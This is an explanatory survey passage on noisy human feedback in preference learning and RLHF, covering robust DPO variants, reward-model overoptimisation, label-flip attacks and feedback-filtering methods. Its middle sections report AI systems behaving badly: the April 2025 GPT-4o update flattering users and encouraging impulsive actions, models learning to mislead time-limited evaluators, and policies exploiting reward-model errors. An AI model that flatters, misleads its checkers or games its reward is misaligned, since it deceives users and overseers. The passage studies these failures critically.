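In robotics, human judgments can often be checked against a reward that the simulator calculates. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this for human comparisons from two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The reward contradicted 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in the other, and the researchers concluded that the labels were exceptionally noisy.

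Noise alone doesn't easily explain why people contradicted the reward more than half the time. Someone who chose at random, or who couldn't tell two similar clips apart, would contradict it half the time. To do worse consistently, people have to be responding to something in the clips that tends to go against the reward. They may have preferred smooth movement, for instance, or judged where the pen ended up when the reward counted its position throughout the clip. A mistake in recording which clip won would have the same effect.

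Chance could also explain these figures if there were few labels. Among 100 independent random answers, 60 or more would contradict the reward about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. The 60% figure is therefore much harder to attribute to chance than the 55% one.

Yang and colleagues trained their own method on these labels, and it scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second. A rival method scored 4.5 and 14. The researchers' training for the pen tasks also rewarded copying the recorded behaviour, which could produce a competent policy even from misleading labels, so the high scores do not establish that the labels contained useful information.

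A better test would sort the comparisons by how much the two clips differed in reward. If people only struggled with close calls, well under half of their labels would contradict the reward in the clear cases. If more than half still did, the researchers could ask people what they were looking for. Reversing all the labels, as Advise would for a teacher with C = 0.4, would make them fit the reward slightly better, but it would be a mistake if people had a sensible standard of their own.

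### Noise to remove or difference to keep

Many disagreements are worth removing, because some questions have right answers and people get them wrong through haste or boredom. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples of inconsistent scoring from an existing dataset. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score and a reworded version the minimum. A model that learned to reproduce such differences would be learning about the labellers' moods and the wording of the questions.

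The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when people can explain their answers and would give them again. Averaging a 4 from expert A and a 2 from expert C gives a 3, which neither would defend. In the study of personalised answers, under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42% of the time. Each person judged answers to their own question, so one person's choice can't show that another's was mistaken. Collecting more labels won't settle whether a reward model should represent the average person, a particular group or each individual, which Liu and colleagues point out is a decision the developer has to make.

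Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possibility, that people sometimes have no preference and answer because someone asked. They classified 44 cases in which a person had given the same reply clearly different scores, and attributed 25 to this lack of preference. These cases show what inconsistency can look like, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

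Asking the same people again can separate some of these explanations. Each row below would produce 68% agreement between two people on a two-way choice:

| Source of the disagreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference, and 20% of labels are slips | 68% |
| Preferences split 90 to 10, and 12.5% of labels are slips | 78% |
| Preferences split 80 to 20, and nobody slips | 100% |

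If people who judge the same items twice agree with themselves no more than they agree with others, random error is enough to explain the disagreement. If they agree with themselves much more, they have stable differences. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which robot actions people find appropriate, has participants judge the same 20 scenes twice and gives more weight to those who repeat their choices more often. Large preference datasets seldom include such repeats, although even a small sample would help separate random error from stable differences.

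If the delay between the two rounds is too short, people may remember their first answers and seem more consistent than they are. Repeat labelling also doesn't detect consistent biases, including differences in how people read the question. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same answers in both rounds, and it may take an interview to discover how they read the word.

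Removing inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters had given harm scores 13 points higher on average. Careless raters may be too lenient, but the scale could explain part of the difference. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who sees degrees of harm uses the middle of the scale, where scores have more room to vary.

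## Language models trained on noisy feedback

Some researchers measure how bad labels affect language models by flipping a known share of the labels and seeing how much worse the trained model performs. Others leave the labels unchanged and test whether a noise-tolerant method beats an ordinary one. Companies occasionally describe what happened when they trained a released product on its users' reactions.

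Most of the experiments report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference.

### Labels flipped on purpose

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, whose loss cancels the effect of uniform label flips on average, on an easy task with very noisy labels. GPT-2 large, a small language model, continued the opening of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs of reviews with clearly different scores, then reversed the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model raised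 the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

Under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 400 clean ones. Robust DPO lost no performance, so a few hundred clean comparisons were probably enough to teach a cheerful tone. The test shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show how well the correction works when good labels are scarce.

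Flipped labels did more damage in a harder task. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, trained GPT-J (6 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and Pythia (2.8 billion) on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues. The table gives each trained model's win rates against the model it started from.

| Task and method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
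|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 73.2 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Summaries, ROPO | 82.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 71.2 |
| Dialogue, DPO | 58.3 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 59.2 |
| Dialogue, ROPO | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 60.4 |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's score by almost 15 points on summaries but did not lower it on dialogue. Liang and colleagues suggest that the dialogue model had little left to learn, because they had already trained it on the preferred answers. Adding 10% random flips shrinks every margin to 0.8 of its size, whatever errors the labels already contain, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as many labels to compensate. A model that does just as well without those extra labels was not limited by a shortage of good labels, which supports their explanation.

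Single scores in this experiment are not very reliable. One baseline, a conservative version of a method called IPO, rose from 53% to 72% on summaries when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels. DPO's overall decline from 73% to 47% is therefore better evidence of how noise affects it than the size of its first drop.

ROPO tolerates flips without knowing their rate. Its loss is P, the probability that the model gives to the answer the label rejected. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 1 − P. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is

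(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

The same policy minimises this loss for every ε below 0.5. The drawback is that the loss treats narrow majorities like large ones. It is lowest when the model is certain of answer A, whether 60% or 90% of people prefer A. Liang and colleagues got better results by mixing in the ordinary DPO loss, but their proof doesn't cover the mixture.

R3M, which gives suspicious labels an offset, also continued to outperform DPO when Bukharin and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels used to train Llama-2 7B. Its advantage was larger on summarization than on dialogue.

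A method can also score well under heavy noise because it learns less from every label. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found that *DPO-PRO*, a cautious variant of DPO, tended to do slightly worse than ordinary methods when 30% of labels were flipped and better when 60% were. At 60%, most labels favour the wrong answer, so a model that largely ignores them has an advantage.

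Randomly flipping labels is still a standard test. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which focuses its corrections on the riskiest parts of an answer, reports the smallest decline among the methods it compares when 20% of labels are flipped at random.

### One recipe for every method

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own models, data and judge. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tests five methods using the training recipe and evaluation code from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026). Each method was used to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, and each run was repeated three times. The win rates are measured against DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

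| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Given the true flip rate, Robust DPO recovered most of the lost performance when 10% of labels were flipped, but only about a third when 30% were. The method corrects for flipped labels on average but can't restore the information lost to them. At a 30% flip rate, 20,000 labels carry about as much information as 3,200 clean ones.

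The two newest methods judge each label separately. PLC-DPO treats a label as partly correct, partly reversed and partly tied, in proportions that depend on how strongly the partly trained model's ranking of the responses matches the label. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each label full weight unless the model's ranking clearly contradicts it, in which case the method lowers the label's weight and can reverse its effect.

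PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both beat DPO even with no added flips, and their scores didn't fall as the flip rate rose. Finding the wrong labels explains only part of this. When Luo and colleagues examined the final models, they found that 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped labels at the three flip rates, exactly what random placement would give. RW-DPO was better at targeting flipped labels, but it flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. The two methods nevertheless scored almost the same.

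PLC-DPO may have found more flips earlier in training. In a separate test by Cho and colleagues with 20% corrupted labels, it gave the "reversed" explanation more weight for a corrupted label than for an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time. Even so, a higher win rate does not prove that a method has identified the errors.

### Labels left as they were

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of wrong labels in real data: annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, low effort and hostile feedback. Of these, only low effort is likely to produce nearly random flips.

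Some of the gains from robust methods persist when no noise is added to the data. On the unaltered helpful-harmless data, Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO improved Llama-2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. R3M, also tested with Llama-2 7B on unaltered data, raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each R3M test used 800 prompts, so each gain is a little under two standard errors if the scores are independent, but seeing similar gains on both tasks makes chance a less likely explanation.

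These studies also suggest very different amounts of noise in the same data. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would imply an error rate of about 25% if both groups were equally accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues got the best results by assuming a flip rate of 10%, the lowest of the four values they tried. R3M gave an offset to only 1.2% of the dialogue labels. These figures measure different things, and none is the share of labels that are wrong. Disagreement includes close calls, the assumed flip rate is a training setting, and R3M's offsets mark only labels that clash strongly with its reward model.

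Cho and colleagues compared methods more broadly, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test drawn from four preference datasets. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average against DPO trained on the same data. Three other robust methods averaged between 49% and 51%, about even with DPO. ROPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 46.7% over all the datasets, with a low of 12.7%. In the same paper's test with 30% random flips, ROPO had scored 57%, second only to PLC-DPO, but that success did not carry over to the other datasets.

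These datasets are also a limited test of human error, because UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge's scores. The main evaluation used a reward model as the judge, which may share some of the same preferences. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 200 answers from the larger Qwen model, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on one test shrank from 2.4 points to a quarter of a point.

Other results on unaltered data are mixed:

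- *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, Dr. DPO, predicted preferences correctly 66.2% of the time, against 63.6% for DPO. With 40% flips the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%, so most of the lead existed before anyone added noise.
- Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, reweighted a small model's answers to be more cautious on ambiguous prompts. Accuracy on the helpful-harmless data stayed at 58%, with a margin of error of about ten points.
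- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, a method first released as wDPO, report improvements over DPO on safety data with four models, and especially with added flips.

A gain on unaltered data could come from handling wrong labels or simply from more careful training. To tell which, researchers would need to check a sample of real labels independently and see whether the method treated the wrong ones differently. Bukharin and colleagues partly did this by using Claude 3 to check some of the labels. Claude's judgments differed more often from the labels that R3M had given an offset. This suggests that R3M finds questionable labels, although Claude's judgments are not an independent record of what people want.

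### Errors with a direction

Random flips weaken every preference equally, but a bias shared by labellers adds a new preference to the data. Suppose labellers pick the longer answer regardless of content 20% of the time and otherwise judge correctly. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer answer is the worse one half the time, so 10% of the labels are wrong. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time, compared with 50% if 10% of the labels were flipped at random instead.

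Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Policy training with β = 0.1 turns that gap into odds of e^(0.41/0.1), or about 57 to 1, in favour of the longer answer. One set of labels therefore trains a model to give needlessly long answers, even though both sets are equally accurate.

Luo and colleagues simulated errors by flipping preference labels in a setting where the true preference was a known weighted sum of features. They measured the angle between the true and learned weights, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. With random flips, DPO and RW-DPO were both about 22° off. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO was 34° off and RW-DPO 32°. RW-DPO was the best of the methods tested, but a learner with the correct labels was only 9° off.

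Like RIME's filter, methods that judge labels by the model's own predictions can treat correct labels as suspect, such as those for short answers when most labels favour long ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-DPO's signal may be unreliable when the model and its starting version share systematic errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem when an attacker deliberately flips labels. Once a model has fitted the attacker's labels, correct labels that oppose them become harder to fit, and a method that gives less weight to poorly fitting labels may suppress the correct ones.

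Any method is also limited in what it can learn from one label. Luo and colleagues consider a learner that knows the true reward gap between two answers and starts by assuming a 50% chance that the label is flipped. They prove that the learner will misjudge whether the label is flipped with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^gap). This minimum is 27% for a gap of 1 and under 1% for a gap of 5. Wrong labels are therefore very hard to identify when the two answers are close in reward, even for a learner that knows exactly what people want.

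Wrong labels on clear cases are easier to spot but do more harm if they go undetected. In simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the comparisons with the largest differences in true reward. With about 6% of labels reversed, a running robot trained with an ordinary reward model still reached 94% of the score it could reach with the true reward. With about 25% reversed, it reached 9% with the ordinary model and 21% with R3M.

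### How optimisation magnifies small errors

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy. The risk grows with more optimisation. The simplest form of optimisation, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above any answer without the flaw. Best-of-n then picks a flawed answer 15% of the time when n is 16, 63% of the time when n is 100, and 98% of the time when n is 400.

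Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the resulting policies with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

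The curves had a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The true score gained was then close to

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the early rate of improvement and b sets how quickly errors offset that improvement. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A penalty for drifting from the starting model acted much like stopping early and didn't clearly improve the true score at a given distance.

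The smaller models erred because they had limited capacity and data, while the large model was correct by definition. In practice, a reward model trained on people's labels can also inherit their biases. If the model used for checking has the same bias, its score may keep rising as the answers get worse. Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines in DPO and related methods in 2024, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

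Later work tries to lower the scores of overrated answers before the policy can exploit them. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly generate several answers, select the one their reward model scores highest, and adjust the model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer. The reward model must also keep predicting the recorded comparisons well, which stops it from becoming too pessimistic. On Reddit summaries, the adjustment raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

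Xu and colleagues could also train a policy without penalizing it for drifting from its starting point, and it performed well even when it had moved far away. However, their theoretical guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that the data cover. The method also treats the recorded comparisons as evidence of what people want. It can lower a score that has little support in the data, but if labellers consistently overrate long answers, the data will support those inflated scores.

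### Approval without correctness

Human evaluators can also overrate answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reading questions and programming problems with known answers. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. They approved more of the model's answers after RLHF, but those answers were not correct more often.

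The evaluators also became worse at recognising mistakes. On the reading questions, they approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The rise past one half on the reading questions is especially serious because a majority vote among independent evaluators would then approve more wrong answers than a single evaluator, not fewer. If three evaluators judged each wrong answer independently at these rates, a majority would have approved 37% of them before training and 72% afterwards.

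In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the original study's code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. The original study still shows that a model's answers can become harder for people to judge, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect.

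### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The company described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

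The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how memory was used and included newer data, and OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem only in combination. The company didn't publish tests of each change on its own, so nobody outside it can tell how much the ratings contributed.

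Random error is a poor explanation for what OpenAI described. If many users sincerely prefer to hear that they are right, collecting more ratings makes that preference clearer, and flattering answers receive higher rewards.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. This test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on users' immediate reactions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the other results were good.

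OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions before a wider release. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B test results are good.

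## Tests of learners that estimate reliability or tolerate faulty parts

A learner that checks its own feedback needs evidence that doesn't share the feedback's faults, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of GPT-4o. Researchers have tried comparing feedback with the results of the learner's actions, other people's opinions and other kinds of feedback. Each design depends on the accuracy of what it compares the feedback with, and fails when that is wrong.

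### Checking feedback against results

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) presents REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), a filter between the teacher and the learning algorithm. It is designed to keep, discard or reverse each of the teacher's labels according to the rewards that followed.

For every action in every state, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that included the action. It then places that total on a scale from 0 to 1:

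share = (best total with this action − lowest total seen) / (highest total seen − lowest total seen)

The trust in a "right" label equals this share, and the trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus the share. REPaIR keeps a label if the trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if the trust is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it.

In the simulated test, a program had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. It got 100 points for finishing correctly, −10 for finishing incorrectly and −1 for every other move, so the best possible total was 94. Suppose the totals so far run from −106 to 94. An action on the best route has a share of 1, so a "wrong" label on it gets a trust of 0 and REPaIR changes it to "right". An action whose best total is −6, halfway along that range, has a share of 0.5, so either label on it gets a trust of 0.5.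 That is between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, so REPaIR discards the label.

The rule tests only whether an action is compatible with success, so a poor move can pass. If the program takes a correctly placed object out of its bin and puts it back, it loses only 2 points and can still score 92. The removal then has a share of 0.99. A teacher who correctly calls the removal "wrong" gets a trust of 0.01, and REPaIR turns the criticism into praise.

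The simulated teacher was always right in some states and always wrong in the others, so its errors were systematic. The researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with ordinary rewards. TAMER-P follows the predicted human feedback with a certain probability, and TAMER-W adds the prediction to the Q-values. The researchers compared each method with REPaIR, at one fixed trust setting, to the same method without REPaIR at ten settings.

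| Base method | Quality levels where REPaIR matched or beat most settings | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER-P | 5 of 6 (83%) | 25 | 18 | 17 |
| TAMER-W | 5 of 6 (83%) | 31 | 13 | 16 |
| Policy shaping | 6 of 6 (100%) | 37 | 11 | 12 |

The last three columns add up the 60 comparisons for each method, and REPaIR does less well on these totals than on the percentages. When 60% or 80% of states had correct feedback, REPaIR was significantly better than none of the ten TAMER-P settings and worse than four, yet both levels count as matches. The comparison also gives equal weight to settings that few designers would choose. With a perfect teacher, half of the policy-shaping settings made the learner treat every label as its opposite, which probably explains most of REPaIR's wins at that level.

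Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the best results came from matching the trust setting to the actual quality of the feedback, so REPaIR is most useful to someone who knows nothing about the teacher. They also acknowledge that REPaIR can reduce TAMER's performance when feedback is perfect. REPaIR improved on Q-learning without a teacher when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or 80% with TAMER-P. A teacher who is wrong everywhere would be as useful as a perfect one if REPaIR reversed every label, but the paper reports no advantage over Q-learning with such a teacher.

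The researchers also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The teacher was an object detector, which sent "right" whenever the gripper seemed to move closer to the cup. The gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions and partly hid it in another eighth. Over 40 attempts, policy shaping scored 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With five runs each, these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the test shows only that a robot can learn with the filter in place.

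REPaIR assumes that the task's reward is correct. On the robot, that reward depended on whether the gripper closed fully after a grasp, which is much easier to detect than the position of a hidden cup. If the reward is wrong, the filter can introduce errors into correct feedback. For example, the sensor on Everitt and colleagues' cleaning robot reports the maximum reward in the shower. The robot would record high totals there, and REPaIR would change a supervisor's correct label of "wrong" to "right".

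### Checking people against one another

The agreement rate between two judges can't show how accurate each of them is. With three judges it can, provided they err independently. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the right answers and each person's accuracy together. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Pattern of answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 |
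| Ann disagrees with the other two | 12 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 14 |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 30 |

The method can start by treating the majority answer as correct, which makes Ann right 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Cal 70%. It then uses these accuracies to recalculate how likely each majority is to be right. When Ann disagrees with Ben and Cal, the odds in their favour are (86/14 × 70/30) / (88/12), or about 2 to 1. Each of those questions therefore counts as two-thirds of a correct answer for Ben and Cal and one-third for Ann. Doing this for every pattern of answers changes the estimates to 86%, 84% and 63%, and after many more rounds they settle at 90%, 80% and 60%.

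With these final accuracies, Ann is right 60% of the time when the other two both disagree with her. The method therefore always gives Ann's answer, and 90% of its answers are right, compared with 88% for the majority vote. The gain is small, but the method has found the best judge without an answer key. Dawid and Skene's full model also gives each person a separate error rate for each type of answer, so it can represent someone who says "yes" too often.

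The method fails when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cal are each right only 60% of the time but always give the same answer, while Ann is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Ben and Cal then agree on every question, and Ann agrees with them on 58%, so the method estimates that Ben and Cal are perfect and that Ann is little better than chance. It also can't distinguish accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% from 10%, 20% and 40%, because reversing all the supposed right answers fits the votes equally well, so it has to assume that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance.

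Erskine and colleagues built a similar calculation into Advise, so that it can take feedback from several trainers and learn each one's C during training. The program starts from the learner's policy, estimates how many of each trainer's labels were right, and updates its estimate of that trainer's C. It then recalculates which actions are best, giving more weight to the more reliable trainers, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A trainer's estimated C therefore rises when their labels agree with the learner's own experience or with the other trainers' labels.

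In a Pac-Man test with true values of C between 0.2 and 0.8, a learner that estimated C did well throughout, while one that always assumed 0.8 did badly when the assumption was wrong. But when the true value was 0.8, the fixed assumption gave the best result of all, so estimating C reduces performance somewhat when the designer already knows its value.

The program starts as if every trainer had already given 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones. For a trainer whose C is 0.3, its estimate would still be 0.6 after 100 labels, even if it could identify exactly which of them were right. The estimate would take 200 labels to fall to 0.5, the point at which Advise begins to reverse the labels, and until then the learner tends to follow bad advice.

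The main experiments used simulated trainers with C = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Some learners got feedback on randomly chosen moves, and others queried the trainers about the moves they were least certain of. The last three rows come from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the learner chose insulin doses and had five trainers. The score in those rows is the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range. The other scores measure reward over all of training.

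| Task | No feedback | Random moves | Uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Frozen Lake, easy map | 0 | 38 | 39 |
| Frozen Lake, medium map | 0 | 31 | 35 |
| Frozen Lake, hard map | 0 | 19 | 26 |
| Diabetes, child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Diabetes, adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Diabetes, adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

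In Taxi, where a cab collects and delivers a passenger, feedback raised the score by only 4%. Choosing which questions to ask made almost no difference there and little difference on the easy Frozen Lake map. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes succeed, the learner is often uncertain because several moves are equally good, so asking about them doesn't help. On the hard map, where every successful route passes through narrow gaps, asking about uncertain moves raised the score by more than a third.

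These results don't show how much the estimates of C contributed, because the researchers didn't test the same group of trainers with fixed or equal values of C. The trainers' errors were also random and independent. If most trainers made the same mistake, their agreement would raise their estimated reliability, and the only evidence against them would be the learner's own rewards.

A single C also can't represent a trainer who knows one subject well and another badly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each teacher a separate rationality constant β for each subject, and choose the question and the teacher together. With a reward gap of 1, a teacher with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

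A less rational teacher is sometimes more informative than a more rational one. Under the paper's formula, when the gap is 1, a single answer from the teacher with β = 2 gives about seven times as much information about the size of the gap as one from the less rational teacher. When the gap is 5, the more rational teacher's answer is almost certain in advance, so the less rational teacher's answer gives nearly 100 times as much information. The calculation requires the values of β, which the main theory assumes are known. In practice a developer would have to estimate them from earlier answers, and a wrong estimate would send questions to the wrong people.

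### Advisers with different reward scales

A learner can also choose its advisers by the rewards it associates with them. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained five programs as advisers, each with its own rewards for reaching the same square on a grid, and let a learner consult whichever had the highest running total of past reward. The learner chose the adviser trained with the smallest reward for reaching the goal (5 points) 93% of the time. It chose the adviser trained with a 100-point reward only 1.5% of the time.

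Mesto and Cruz conclude that learners prefer cautious, consistent advisers, and compare this to risk aversion in people. However, the selection rule contains no measure of consistency. Their explanation for the preference is that early attempts mostly fail, so advisers with small penalties per step build up better totals. But by this explanation, the learner should have preferred another adviser, which had a smaller penalty (0.01 per step, against 0.05) and a larger reward for the goal (10 points).

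The running total may have made the learner keep choosing an adviser it favoured early on. Mesto and Cruz point out that an adviser the learner consults more often collects more reward, which makes the learner consult it again. Using the average reward per consultation would remove that advantage. The size of the rewards was also a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because the shortest route to the goal is best under all five scoring rules.

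In a separate experiment, researchers moved the goal every ten episodes and varied how often advisers were available and how often they were correct. The learner followed any advice it received, and wrong advice always recommended the worst move. It did well only when both availability and accuracy were at least 60%. The researchers tested only multiples of 20%, so the limits could be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

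### Combining different kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of feedback to learn one reward function: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a person halts the learner after too many mistakes. Each kind has its own formula for the probability that a person would give that feedback under a particular reward function. The program looks for rewards that make all the feedback probable, so evidence from the other three kinds can counter a mistaken rating.

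To test this, the researchers made one kind of simulated feedback noisier than the program assumed. The scores below are averages of ten runs on each of two small maps. A random policy scores 0, and 100 is about the best possible. With clean feedback of all four kinds, the program scored 100 on both maps.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff map, this kind alone | Cliff map, all four kinds | Sparse map, this kind alone | Sparse map, all four kinds |
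|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 | 10 | 50 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| All four | – | 43 | – | 50 |

The other feedback compensated almost completely for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration. Corrupting all four kinds was no worse than corrupting demonstrations alone, even though the program had only one demonstration on each map, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

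This may be because the formula for demonstrations treats every move as a separate choice. If the program assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, each mistaken move becomes strong evidence for the wrong rewards. The odds of choosing a move that is 1 point worse are about 1 to 3 at β = 1 but 1 to 148 at β = 5. Advise is overconfident in the same way when Ĉ is too high.

The program would have done better to discard the corrupted demonstration. When all feedback was clean, every pair of feedback types, including those without demonstrations, scored above 70 on both maps. The design therefore relies on its assumptions about how noisy each kind of feedback is. Baur and colleagues say that a program could estimate these noise levels too, but in this test the program kept the wrong values. They also acknowledge that real people may have systematic biases that their simulated feedback lacked.

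Combining the evidence in one calculation worked better than averaging four separately trained reward models, which scored 55 on the cliff map and 94 on the sparse one. Averaging probably did worse because separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem long before machines learned from people. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method is to run three copies of a machine and pass their answers through a part that outputs the majority answer.

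Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, and the voting part itself fails with probability ε. If the copies fail independently, the chance of a wrong output is

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

where the last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. With copies that are wrong 20% of the time and voting parts that fail 1% of the time, one round of voting lowers the error rate to 11%. Three copies of that whole arrangement lower it to 4.4%, and a third round to 1.6%. It then settles just above 1%, because the last voting part can always fail.

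This works only if ε is below 1/6. If the voting parts fail 20% of the time, repeated rounds push the error rate towards 50%, however few errors the copies had at first. The 1/6 limit also applies only to the most favourable case, in which all three inputs should carry the same message. For a complete machine, von Neumann's construction needs ε below 0.73%.

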